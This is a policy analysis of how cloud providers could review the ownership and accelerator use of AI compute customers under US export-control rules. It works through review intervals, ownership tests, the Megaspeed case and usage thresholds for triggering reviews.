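With a $1,180 review and a 5 percent yearly rate of change, yearly reviews are best if a year of wrong ownership information does $47,200 of harm. That is less than 0.3 percent of the $17.3 million a year that Fernhill pays for 800 GPUs. Nobody can put a precise dollar value on harm to national security, but it plausibly exceeds $47,200 for a customer that an arms-embargoed country secretly controls. However, the $47,200 is an average over all changes of owner, and most new owners are harmless. If one change in a hundred were dangerous, each dangerous one would have to do $4.72 million of harm a year to justify yearly reviews.

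Because of the square root, the review interval should vary less than customer size does. If harm is proportional to computing power, a customer with a hundredth as many accelerators should have a review a tenth as often. Fernhill would have needed one every ten years when it had 8 GPUs, and needs one every year now that it has 800.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every review finds whatever has changed. This is reasonable if the customer simply forgot to report a new address, but a customer who is hiding an owner will say that nothing has changed. If each review has a chance *p* of exposing the hidden owner, the average wait before discovery is T(1/p − 1/2). If one review in five succeeds, the average wait is four and a half years with yearly reviews and more than 22 years with reviews every five years.

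Better reviews shorten the wait before a review catches the customer. If yearly reviews succeeded half the time, the wait would fall to a year and a half. A provider that kept the weaker review would have to repeat it every four months to do as well. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes each review is an independent chance to catch the customer, and a forged document that passed one review will probably pass the next. For customers who might be hiding something, the provider should therefore spend more on each review before it makes reviews more frequent.

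A predictable timetable also helps anyone who plans around it. A buyer who takes over a company the day after its yearly review has almost a year before the next one, about twice the average the formula assumes. The provider could vary the dates a little without doing more reviews.

Customers also change owners at different rates. Suppose one in five customers are start-ups that change owners at a rate of 21 percent a year and the rest do so at 1 percent, so the average is still 5 percent. If everyone is reviewed every five years, 9.6 percent of files are stale, and about four-fifths of those belong to the start-ups. Reviewing the start-ups every year and the others every five years cuts the stale share to 3.9 percent. Reviewing everyone every year would cut it to 2.4 percent, but would take almost three times as many reviews as the mixed schedule.

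This is a good argument for intervals that depend on the customer, as in the EU and India. But these intervals depend on putting customers in the right group, which Nationwide and Barclays both failed to do. A cloud provider can at least tell a young company from an established one, and a large customer from a small one.

Slow reviews also lengthen the interval. If the next year starts only when the last review ends, a yearly review that takes as long as Barclays' did happens only every two years. If 5 percent of records go out of date each year, the share that is out of date at any given time then nearly doubles, from 2.5 to 4.8 percent. A rule should therefore set a date for finishing the review as well as for starting it.

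An average is also a poor guide to any one customer. If Fernhill's provider had checked Fernhill's owners every March from 2022, it would have found the investor who bought 30 percent in September 2025 at the March 2026 review. That review would have come a month before the April sale, which the provider would have found in March 2027. A single review after five years would also have found the sale in March 2027.

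### Intervals for cloud customers

Yearly reviews seem about right for the largest accelerator customers. They are affordable and match the EU's maximum interval between reviews for higher-risk bank customers. Quarterly reviews would cost four times as much and mostly confirm what the provider already knew.

Mid-sized customers could confirm their owners once a year, with a full review only if something had changed or looked wrong. If each confirmation took 20 minutes and cost $39, a provider with 40,000 such customers would spend about $1.6 million a year, plus the cost of any full reviews. Annual confirmation would mainly reveal changes that customers report honestly, but a customer who lied would have made a false statement on a known date, which could help the provider end the contract and help investigators later.

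Scheduled checks make little sense for the smallest accounts. If a check costs $39 and a year of stale information does $10 of harm, the best interval between checks at a 5 percent annual rate of change is about 12 years. Most small accounts would probably close before then.

| Customer | Timetable | Yearly cost for a provider with a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1 percent by accelerators | Full review every year | $11.8 million |
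| Next 4 percent | Confirmation of owners every year | $1.6 million |
| Everyone else | None; check when something happens | Depends on how many have an event |

A provider should move a customer up a group as soon as the customer's use grows. If Fernhill's provider waited until the next scheduled review to do this, Fernhill could use 800 GPUs for years while still being reviewed on the schedule for a customer with 8.

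These intervals are all too long for a single training run. Heim and colleagues give the example of a frontier run that lasts 90 days. A yearly review has a 25 percent chance of starting during such a run, and a five-yearly review has a 5 percent chance. If a review takes 30 days, a yearly one has about a 16 percent chance of both starting and finishing during the run. Barclays allows up to 90 days for a review after an event, which is as long as the whole run.

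To catch every training run reliably through scheduled reviews alone, providers would have to review large customers at least four times a year, including those not training anything. Confirming who owns a customer just before handing over the accelerators would be cheaper and more useful. If 5 percent of customers change owners each year, the chance of a change between that check and the end of a 90-day run is only 1.2 percent. Customers who keep the same accelerators for years would still need the yearly review.

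## Which changes of ownership or control should trigger a review, and how would a provider learn of them?

With yearly reviews, a provider learns of a new owner about six months late on average. To learn sooner, it has to decide which changes warrant a review before the next scheduled one and arrange to hear about them. US rules and one AI company's policy define these changes in four different ways, so the same purchase can count under one definition but not another.

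### Four tests of ownership and control

Under the 2024 proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), only an individual can meet the test of 25 percent ownership or substantial control, so when a corporation buys part of a customer, the provider has to look for the individuals behind the corporation. The purchase doesn't change a US customer's status as a US person, because BIS counts any company organized under US law as one, whoever owns it.

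The 2026 remote-access rule targets companies based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company counts as Chinese. BIS's May 2026 guidance applies the same test to chip sales but does not specify how large a stake makes one company another's parent.

The January 2026 Federal Register text on chip sales to China also uses this test. License applicants must list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. A takeover after the application could make the list wrong.

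Even a takeover by a buyer from a friendly country can change what the law requires. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but makes an exception for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. If a Japanese group bought such a company, later shipments could lose the exception.

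The third test comes from the Affiliates Rule, which concerns the Entity List. The list names foreign organizations the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and exporters need a license to supply them. Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so the company could try to avoid them by setting up a new subsidiary. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions to any foreign entity in which listed entities own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together.

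The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paused it from 10 November 2025 in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold through 10 January 2027. It will then apply again unless BIS extends the pause. The law firm Blank Rome explains that, during the pause, the restrictions generally apply only to the listed parties themselves, though exporters should still look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary will pass goods to its parent.

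The Affiliates Rule governs exports, so even when it is in force, a cloud provider would not generally have to apply it to a customer who only logs in. The provider could still use the rule's method in its own reviews.

In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, barred customers that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. Anthropic mainly sells access to models, but a cloud provider could put the same condition in its contracts without waiting for a law.

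### One start-up under the four tests

Oakmere, another invented US start-up, rents enough accelerators in a Malaysian data center to exceed the remote-access threshold. Its American founder initially owns all the shares. A Chinese corporation on the Entity List buys 30 percent and later raises its stake to 55 percent. The corporation has thousands of shareholders, none of whom owns more than a few percent. In another version, a Chinese investor owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which buys 45 percent of Oakmere.

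| Event | 2024 BIS proposal | 2026 remote-access rule | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corporation buys 30 percent | Only if an individual gains substantial control | No, though due diligence should find the stake | No | No |
| The corporation reaches 55 percent | Only if an individual gains substantial control | Yes, on the likeliest reading | No, because Oakmere is a US company | Yes |
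| The investor's holding company buys 45 percent | Yes | Probably not | No | Probably not |

The 2024 proposal would identify the investor but could miss the corporation, even after the corporation acquires a majority. The remote-access rule does the reverse. BIS wrote the proposal mainly to find individual hackers, whereas its chip controls focus on companies and countries. A provider concerned with both has to ask who the individual owners are and which company is the ultimate parent.

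The Affiliates Rule doesn't cover Oakmere because it applies only to foreign entities. If Oakmere were Brazilian, the 55 percent stake would count. If Oakmere remained American but had a subsidiary in Singapore, the rule would probably cover the subsidiary, because the corporation would indirectly own most of it. A cloud provider that adopted this test would need to apply it to domestic customers as well.

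### Counting indirect and combined stakes

The investor owns 60 percent of the holding company, which owns 45 percent of Oakmere. Multiplying the two gives a stake of 27 percent, which is roughly the investor's share of any profits. Measured by control, the stake is 45 percent, because an investor with a majority of the holding company can decide how it votes all its Oakmere shares.

Both figures are above 25 percent, so the method makes no difference here. But if the investor owned 51 percent of the holding company, multiplying would give just under 23 percent, even though the investor would have as much control as before. Each extra partly owned company lowers the multiplied share further. If a person owns 60 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of a second company, which owns 60 percent of the customer, that person controls the customer but has a multiplied share of only 21.6 percent.

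A rule that multiplies ownership percentages gives people a reason to add companies to the chain. "Owns or controls" in the 2024 proposal seems to allow the other method, but the definition doesn't specify which to use.

The Affiliates Rule covers indirect ownership. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the restrictions apply to C. The restrictions also apply to Company D because C owns half of it, even though the two listed companies' indirect share of D is only 25 percent (half of their 50 percent).

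The Affiliates Rule also adds owners' stakes together, which the 2024 proposal does not. Under the proposal, five unconnected foreign investors with 20 percent each could own all of Oakmere without any of them reaching the threshold. The remote-access rule may have a similar weakness. If two unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30 percent, Chinese companies would own most of Oakmere, but neither would clearly be its parent. Anthropic's test refers to "companies" in the plural, so it appears to add their stakes together.

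### Mergers, board seats, moved headquarters and transferred accounts

A buyer can take over a customer in several legal forms, not all of which are visible to a cloud provider. If the buyer purchases the shares, the customer remains the same company with the same contract. If the customer merges into the buyer and ceases to exist, a new name will probably appear on the account. If the buyer sets up a small subsidiary and merges it into the customer, the customer survives under a new parent and the provider again sees no difference. A trigger based on a new contracting party would catch only the second form. It would be better to trigger a review whenever somebody new gains the power to direct the customer.

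An investor can have a lot of influence with a small stake. Suppose the Chinese corporation buys only 15 percent of Oakmere but also gets two of the five board seats and a veto over the budget. This deal meets none of the percentage tests, though it might count as substantial control under the 2024 proposal. In the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a red flag, so the exporter has to investigate further but does not automatically need a license. That approach seems sensible for cloud providers too, because many investors ask for board seats simply to protect their money.

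"Substantial control" could also cover too much. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, a US law on reporting company owners, the term includes senior officers and anyone who can appoint or remove them. If a cloud rule borrowed that definition, each new chief executive or finance chief would trigger a review. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large customers and each replaces one senior officer every two years. The provider would get 5,000 notices a year about new officers, compared with 500 about new owners if 5 percent of customers changed owner each year. It could instead collect most officers' names at the yearly review.

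A customer's headquarters can move without any change in ownership. If Oakmere's founder moved the company's management from Boston to Shenzhen, the remote-access rule would presumably treat Oakmere as a Chinese-headquartered customer. Under the 2024 proposal, it would remain a US company with an American owner. Headquarters can also be hard to determine, since a company may have its registered office in one country and its managers in another. A provider could ask where the senior managers work and compare the answer with where administrators log in from. Login locations are weak evidence, though, because administrators may be travelling, be outsourced staff or use software that hides their location.

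The customer can also hand over the account itself. It might sell one product along with the servers that run it, or simply give somebody the password. None of the four tests is designed to detect this, because the ownership of the company on file stays the same. If the customer asks to transfer the account, the provider can treat the recipient as a new customer and identify it in full. In an informal transfer, the provider might notice a new administrator's email address, a new payment card and logins from a new country in the same week. Each of these is common, but all three together are a good reason to ask the customer whether someone else now controls the account.

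The 2024 proposal would have given providers some of this evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted them to record the IP address, date and time of each login or administrative action by foreign customers, for "ongoing verification" of who owned or controlled the account. The requirement would not have covered entirely American accounts, even though those accounts might be the most useful to a foreign buyer.

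### A gap in the 2024 proposal

Under the 2024 proposal, a US customer triggers a review when it gains a foreign beneficial owner. The duty in section 7.302(f) to report new owners seems to ensure that the provider learns of the change.

But another paragraph may cancel that duty for American-owned customers, who matter most here. Under section 7.302(d)(2)(iv), once a provider has verified that a customer and all its beneficial owners are American, the account "will not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". Section 7.302(d)(1)(i) has a similar exemption. Section 7.302(f) is in the same subpart, so on a literal reading the customer no longer has to report a foreign investor who would bring the account back under the rule.

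Suppose Oakmere opens its account after the rule takes effect, and the provider verifies that its founder is American. A year later, a foreign individual buys 30 percent of the company. Oakmere now has a foreign beneficial owner but may have no duty to tell the provider, although a customer that already had one foreign owner would have to report a second. The same problem affects Fernhill, whose founder is assumed to be American, if its provider verified this before the September 2025 investment.

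BIS probably did not intend this result. One could argue that the exemption lasts only as long as all the owners are American, which fits the preamble, and that section 7.302(f) sets out what providers must put in their programs and makes no exception for American customers. Both arguments are reasonable, but a provider that never asked its exempt customers about new owners could cite the plain wording in its defense.

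The proposal is also inconsistent about which changes customers must report. Section 7.302(f) mentions only the addition of beneficial owners, but the certification form asks the provider how it learns of "any changes" to a customer's ownership, including the removal of an owner. If Oakmere's founder sold all the shares to ten people with 10 percent each, Oakmere would have no new 25 percent owner to report, even though the founder, whom the provider had checked, would no longer own any shares.

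By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security was clear that providers would have to notify Commerce of any significant change in their own corporate structure, and to do so outside the yearly schedule.

A new rule could easily close the gap by making the exemption conditional on the customer agreeing to report changes of ownership, and by ending it when a foreign beneficial owner joins. For most American customers, this would add one contract term and no further checks.

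### How a provider would find out

The most direct way to learn of a change is from the customer, and a contract can require the customer to report it. Many contracts forbid a customer to transfer the contract without consent, but that clause doesn't help when a buyer purchases the customer's shares. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that even a merger did not breach such a clause, because the acquired company survived as the buyer's subsidiary. A provider therefore needs a separate clause that defines a change of control and sets a deadline for reporting it.

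A company negotiating its own sale often can't tell its suppliers, so requiring notice before the deal is public may be unrealistic. Requiring it on the day the sale closes is more practical. If the customer had 30 days after closing to give notice, a buyer could complete a third of a 90-day training run before the provider learned of the sale.

Older contracts may not contain such a clause. Providers can usually change the standard terms that small customers accept online, but they might need the consent of a large customer with a negotiated three-year contract. The customers whose owners matter most could therefore be the last to accept the duty, unless a law imposes it on all customers.

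Yearly declarations are a useful backup, especially if the questions are specific. A provider can ask which company is at the top of the group, whether anybody has gained the right to appoint a director, and where the senior managers work, rather than just whether anything has changed. Such questions may remind a customer of a sale it forgot to report, but a customer that wants to hide a sale will lie in the declaration too.

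Company registers can sometimes reveal such a lie. Companies House publishes the names of people with significant control of British companies, and companies generally have 14 days to report a change. Most US states do not record who owns a company.

The Corporate Transparency Act was supposed to fill this gap by requiring millions of US companies, from January 2024, to tell FinCEN who owned at least 25 percent of them or exercised substantial control, and to report changes within 30 days. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. Under the original rules, Fernhill might have had to report its September 2025 investor by October, but because of the exemption it didn't have to.

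Cloud providers lost relatively little from this exemption. The database was never public. Government agencies could use it, and so could banks with a customer's consent, but cloud providers could not. The act also exempted large operating companies from the start, generally those with more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in US revenue, and many large accelerator customers would have qualified. Still, a smaller company that had to send FinCEN an update within 30 days could easily have sent its cloud provider a copy, and the later exemption removed that opportunity.

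Deal news works best for companies listed on a US stock exchange. An investor who buys more than 5 percent of such a company and may try to influence it generally has five business days to disclose the stake. The company has four business days to report a change of control, and large mergers usually become public months before they close. Private start-ups can keep an investment quiet, or announce it months late and name only the largest investor, so news alerts would probably have missed Fernhill's first foreign shareholder.

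Commercial data companies combine registers, filings and news to trace company ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed exporters to vendors that already apply a 50 percent test for financial sanctions, but acknowledged that public information about private companies may be scarce and that ownership structures in some jurisdictions are opaque. A vendor can connect scattered records quickly, but it can't identify an owner whom none of its sources name. A vendor's sanctions product may also flag only owners on official lists, while a provider applying the headquarters test needs to know about any Chinese parent.

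| Source | Likely delay | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | None to 30 days, depending on the deadline | Customers who forget or lie; old contracts without the clause |
| Yearly declaration | Six months on average | Customers who lie |
| Company register | Two weeks or more where the law requires updates | Most US owners; stakes below the threshold |
| Deal news | Often negative for large public mergers, because the news precedes the sale | Most private deals and small investors |
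| Commercial data | The delay in the original source, plus the vendor's own | Whatever the original sources leave out |

The Affiliates Rule puts the burden of missing ownership information on the exporter. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't determine the percentage, it must resolve the question, get a license or find an applicable exception before shipping. The exporter can also be liable for an honest mistake, whereas liability under the remote-access rule requires "knowledge".

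BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer license applications. Exporters would presumably have to research far more than 245 companies, since most searches would find no listed owner. A cloud rule could reduce this work by requiring large customers to supply an ownership chart, which the provider would compare with registers and commercial data.

### What Megaspeed's corporate history shows

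Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud computing company that buys Nvidia chips. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), and later separated from the Chinese game company 7Road. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found seven subsidiaries across five overseas markets in Megaspeed's 2024 accounts. They also traced a financing link with the Chinese technology company Alibaba through units in Singapore and Malaysia.

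US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China, which the company denies doing. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months had found no evidence of violations. Nvidia has also rejected the claim that chips went to China. The same article reports a separate investigation in Singapore into corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

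The dispute has already affected policy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November remote-access rule as the first policy response to a scandal that involved Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and renewed scrutiny of Megaspeed. A supplier can learn from the corporate facts without deciding whether the smuggling allegations are true.

A customer's separation from its parent company is a change of control, even though it can make the customer look safer. A company that leaves a Chinese group and has no other Chinese parent stops counting as Chinese under the headquarters test that day. A provider that reviewed customers only when they gained a foreign owner would miss the separation. The provider should ask who bought the shares, who paid for them, and whether the former parent still has influence through loans, staff or a right to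 buy the company back.

A search for "Megaspeed" could miss older records under its former name, "7Road International". Company registers usually give each company a number that stays the same when its name changes, so a provider should store the number and search for former names. The provider would also need to link the accounts of any of Megaspeed's seven subsidiaries that were customers, because each could sign its own contract and a change in the parent's ownership or control would affect them all.

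The financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed would not count under any of the four ownership tests. A lender owns no shares, although a loan agreement can give it a veto over asset sales or new borrowing. The link does not show that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed, but a provider that asked only about shareholders would have no reason to look at financing. It could ask its largest customers whether any lender or major client has a right to approve their management decisions.

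Control through people is even harder to establish. Megaspeed says its former executive Alice Huang has had no role since August 2025, while Singapore says she downplayed her role (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). A list of directors can't resolve a disagreement about informal influence. A provider could check who signs contracts and who gives instructions about the account, but it would still depend heavily on what the customer's staff told it.

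Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The count can help show whether any chips are missing, but an investigator would also need ownership documents, contracts and usage records to find out who controls Megaspeed or uses its chips remotely.

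### Choosing which changes to act on

A provider should fully review a large customer when it gets a new majority owner or ultimate parent, separates from an old parent, moves its headquarters to another country, or transfers its account. The provider can start with a short check for smaller changes, such as a new stake of at least 25 percent, counted by whichever method gives the higher figure, or a smaller stake that comes with a board seat or veto. It would move to a full review if the answers raised doubts.

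The extra work is affordable. If 5 percent of the provider's 10,000 large accelerator customers had one of the major changes each year and another 20 percent had a smaller one, the provider would spend $590,000 on full reviews of the first group ($1,180 each) and $78,000 on short checks of the second ($39 each). The total is less than 6 percent of the $11.8 million it costs to review every large customer once a year.

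Prompt notices could be worth much more than that. With yearly reviews alone and 500 changes of owner a year, about 250 files are out of date at any moment. If customers report 400 of those changes 30 days after they happen, and the yearly reviews find the other 100, the number falls to about 83. To get the same result without notices, the provider would have to review every customer every four months, which would cost $35.4 million a year.

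However, the 100 changes that customers do not report probably include most of the dangerous ones, because a new owner with something to hide is unlikely to notify the provider. Registers and commercial data are the best chance of finding these changes before the next review. If they revealed half of them after two months, the number of out-of-date files would fall only from 83 to about 66. The data might still be worth buying, since the changes it revealed could include dangerous ones.

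## When should a jump in accelerator use trigger a review?

A jump in accelerator use is the easiest trigger event for a provider to detect, because the provider already counts the accelerators each customer rents for billing. To learn that a customer has a new owner, it depends on the customer, a register or the news. But a jump in use is hard to interpret, since most customers who suddenly rent more are just growing.

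### What a provider can see without reading customer data

To run and bill for its service, a provider records which chips a customer rents, how many, where and for how long. It can usually also measure how much data moves between the customer's servers, how much leaves for the internet, and how much electricity the servers draw, all without opening the customer's files.

These records give some idea of what the customer is doing. A large training run typically keeps many chips busy at once for weeks, with servers exchanging a lot of data with each other and sending little to the outside world. Answering users' questions with a finished model produces internet traffic that rises and falls over the day. But many customers train models and serve users on the same chips, and some training methods have the model produce large amounts of text as it learns, which makes training look more like ordinary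 use.

| Signal | When the provider gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quota request or sales order | Before the customer has the chips | The customer may never use what it asked for |
| Reservation | Before the chips start work | Reserved chips can sit idle |
| Chip-hours | Continuously | They show how much, but not what for |
| Network traffic and power | Continuously, if the provider keeps the records | They give only a rough idea of the purpose |
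| Monthly bill | After the month ends | It is late, and prices change |

If a customer starts a 90-day training run on 1 June, a third of the run is over by the time the June bill arrives. Price changes also make bills an unreliable measure of use. If the price of a GPU-hour halves, a customer can double the number of chips it uses without spending more.

### Quota requests as a point of review

The large cloud providers already limit how many accelerators a customer can start without asking. Amazon Web Services sets a limit in virtual processors for each family of servers in each region. Its server with eight H100s has 192 virtual processors, so if Fernhill rented H100s on demand from Amazon, it would need a limit of 19,200 to go from 8 GPUs to 800. Google Cloud limits particular GPU models by region and can also limit a project's GPUs across all regions.

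Providers use these quotas to share out scarce chips, protect customers from accidental bills and limit what a thief can do with a stolen card. Software approves some requests for a higher quota, and staff review others. Since the provider is already deciding whether to let the customer have more, asking who owns the company at that point would add little work.

However, a trigger based on quota requests can miss a customer that already has enough unused quota. If Fernhill had obtained a limit of 1,000 GPUs in 2023 for a project it then dropped, it could have gone from 8 to 800 in June 2026 without requesting more. Existing accounts are more likely than new ones to have unused quota. A provider could cancel accelerator quota that a customer has not used for a year, or it could apply the trigger to actual use as well as to requests. Large customers often negotiate reserved capacity with a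 sales team instead of requesting quota, so the trigger has to cover those orders too.

### Absolute levels, growth ratios and a customer's own pattern

A provider can define a jump by the level a customer's use reaches, by how many times it has grown, or by how unusual the change is for that customer. To compare use across different chips, the provider needs a common unit, and total processing performance (TPP) works reasonably well. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by eight gives 15,832 TPP. With 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, but each operation counts twice as much, so the result is almost the same.

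The 2026 remote-access rule uses a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. It takes 758 H100s to exceed it, and 757 fall just short.

| Change in a customer's chips | Growth | TPP before | TPP after | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s to 64 | 8 times | 0.13 million | 1.0 million | No |
| 700 H100s to 800 | 14 percent | 11.1 million | 12.7 million | Yes, newly |
| 8 H100s to 800 | 100 times | 0.13 million | 12.7 million | Yes, newly |
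| 400 H100s to 400 B200s | None in the number of chips | 6.3 million | 14.4 million | Yes, newly |

The last row uses about 36,000 TPP for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. A provider that counted chips would see no change, even though the customer's computing power had more than doubled.

An absolute level suits a rule about harm because what a customer can do with accelerators depends on how many it has, regardless of recent growth. It is also easy to explain in a contract. However, a customer that crosses a single level at 758 chips and later rents 50,000 never crosses it again, so a provider needs several levels. Customers can also deliberately stay just below a published level.

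A growth ratio is better for detecting that a customer has changed. An account that goes from 8 chips to 64 may have a new project, a new owner or a thief using it, and any of these can happen to an account of any size. But ratios are less useful when the numbers are small. A student who rents one GPU in March and eight in April has the same growth ratio as the customer in the first row, and the ratio is undefined for a customer who starts from zero.

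A ratio that compares each month's use with the previous month's does not detect slow growth. A customer that starts with 100 H100s and adds 10 percent a month will pass 758 in the 22nd month without coming close to doubling its use in any single month. The provider can fix this by comparing current use with use at the last review. On that measure, the same customer's use has quadrupled by the 15th month.

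The third method compares a customer with its own past. If a customer normally uses μ chips and its use varies around that with a standard deviation of σ, the provider can score a new level *x* as

z = (x − μ) / σ

and look into scores above, say, 4. A retailer that quadruples its use every December would not set off an alarm the fourth time it did so, although a growth ratio would flag it every year. A company that has used 700 chips for two years with a standard deviation of 20 would score 5 when it moved to 800.

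This score depends as much on how steady the customer's use was before as on how much it has changed. If σ were 100 instead of 20, the same move to 800 would score only 1. Steady customers would face questions about minor changes, while erratic ones could add hundreds of chips unnoticed. New accounts have no past use to compare against. The method is best for spotting stolen accounts, where the concern is that someone other than the customer may be in control. It is a poor basis for a legal duty because customers can't tell in advance what will trigger a review.

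### How much training the thresholds allow

TPP measures speed, so a customer who rents 800 H100s for an afternoon has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year, even though the first can do far less training. Rules about AI models have therefore usually been based on the total number of operations instead.

To convert one into the other, take an H100 at 16-bit precision, which does up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of that. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, 758 chips do

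758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

President Biden's revoked executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, about 43 times what 758 H100s would perform in 90 days. Reaching it in that time would take about 32,500 H100s at the same efficiency. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 chips implies that each chip achieves about 22 percent of its top speed. At that speed, 758 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

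The remote-access threshold is thus far too low to single out frontier training, but that much computing power is still useful. Training DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, not counting earlier experiments. H800s calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. With 758 H100s, the same number of chip-hours would take about five months. BIS also wrote that the rule concerns computing power sufficient to run advanced models as well as to train them. A company that runs a finished model may need many chips at once without accumulating a large training total.

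Other official thresholds are higher, partly because they were set for other purposes. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export rule that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded. The exception allowed exports of up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient in a calendar year, on the grounds that such amounts posed no significant national security risk. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the current threshold. The two figures are compatible because the exception counted chips shipped to a recipient, whereas the new threshold counts computing provided to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

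The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises chip sellers to look more closely at data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, since these could provide enough computing to train models for companies in countries of concern. If each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 6,700 of them. A data center could exceed the remote-access threshold with about a ninth of that number.

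| Threshold | Roughly equal to | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 758 H100s | Finding overseas data centers that provide significant computing to companies from listed countries |
| 26,900,000 TPP a year (rescinded) | 1,700 H100s | Letting small chip shipments through |
| 10 megawatts | 6,700 H100s | Choosing which data centers a chip seller should question |
| 10^26 operations (revoked) | 32,500 H100s for 90 days | Finding developers of frontier models |

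None of these thresholds was designed to tell a provider when a customer has changed, so a cloud rule that adopted one would be using a number chosen for another purpose. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, the provider would not notice Fernhill for years. With a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, it would notice Fernhill in June 2026, but only because Fernhill's 800 accelerators happen to be slightly more than the 758 needed to reach that threshold.

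### When no single customer needs to jump

Under the remote-access rule, an increase from 700 H100s to 800 could mean that the data center needs a license if the customer is a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, but it has no legal effect if the customer has no link to a listed country. The operator's concern is therefore the total it provides to customers linked to listed countries, which can exceed the licensing threshold without an unusual change in any account.

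Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 75 H100s in one data center, for a total of 11.9 million TPP. If each adds one chip, the total rises to 12.03 million and crosses the threshold, but no sensible growth ratio would flag an increase from 75 to 76. If the ten companies changed nothing, an eleventh that signed up for 8 chips would also push the total over the threshold.

Morrison Foerster and Wiley Rein seem to differ on whether the rule adds customers together in this way. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the threshold as applying to a data center that serves companies from the listed countries, which agrees with Morrison Foerster's reading. The introduction to the rule is ambiguous, because BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The cautious course is to add all the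 customers together, since an operator that counts them separately would risk its license if BIS intended a combined total.

The sum may also have to include more than one data center. According to Morrison Foerster, facilities count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer had 400 H100s in each of two linked data centers, its total would be 12.7 million TPP. If the data centers were not linked, each would be counted separately and neither would exceed 6.4 million. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider using separate computing resources for customers from the listed countries.

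An operator in this position needs a running total more than an alarm for jumps. It could borrow Egan and Heim's idea of warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the limit, which here would come at 379 and 607 H100s. The second warning would leave room for 150 more chips while the operator applied for a license or turned down new orders. But if a customer with 200 chips comes under a Chinese parent company and nobody notices, the operator's total will be 200 too low.

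A cloud provider cannot tell from the number of chips a customer rents whether the exemption for commercial recommender systems still applies. A Chinese social media company might rent 1,000 H100s to choose which videos people see, and the license requirement would not apply. If it later used the same chips to train a language model, the exemption would presumably no longer cover them, but the number of chips, the hours of use and the bill could all stay the same.

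### Red flags for chip sellers

The May 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 11 red flags that may indicate that someone is evading chip controls. BIS wrote them for companies that sell chips, so none covers a customer's cloud use, but several are easy to adapt.

One warning sign is that a customer bought advanced chips before October 2022, when the main US controls began, and received significantly more afterwards. Another is that the customer had never received any before that date. These made sense as signs that a company in a third country had started buying for someone in China. If applied to cloud accounts in 2026, they would cover a huge number of ordinary businesses, because demand for AI computing has grown so much since 2022. Fernhill would meet the first even if its founder had kept every share. Comparing a customer's use with its level at the last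 review would be more informative than comparing it with the level at a fixed date, which becomes more outdated every year.

Other red flags concern whether an order makes sense for the buyer. A buyer with only a home address is suspicious if they order too many chips for personal use. So is a freight forwarder or a non-electronics retailer that wants many AI servers. A cloud provider could apply the same reasoning when a two-person design studio asks for 800 GPUs. A well-funded start-up with two founders, however, might have a good reason for the same request.

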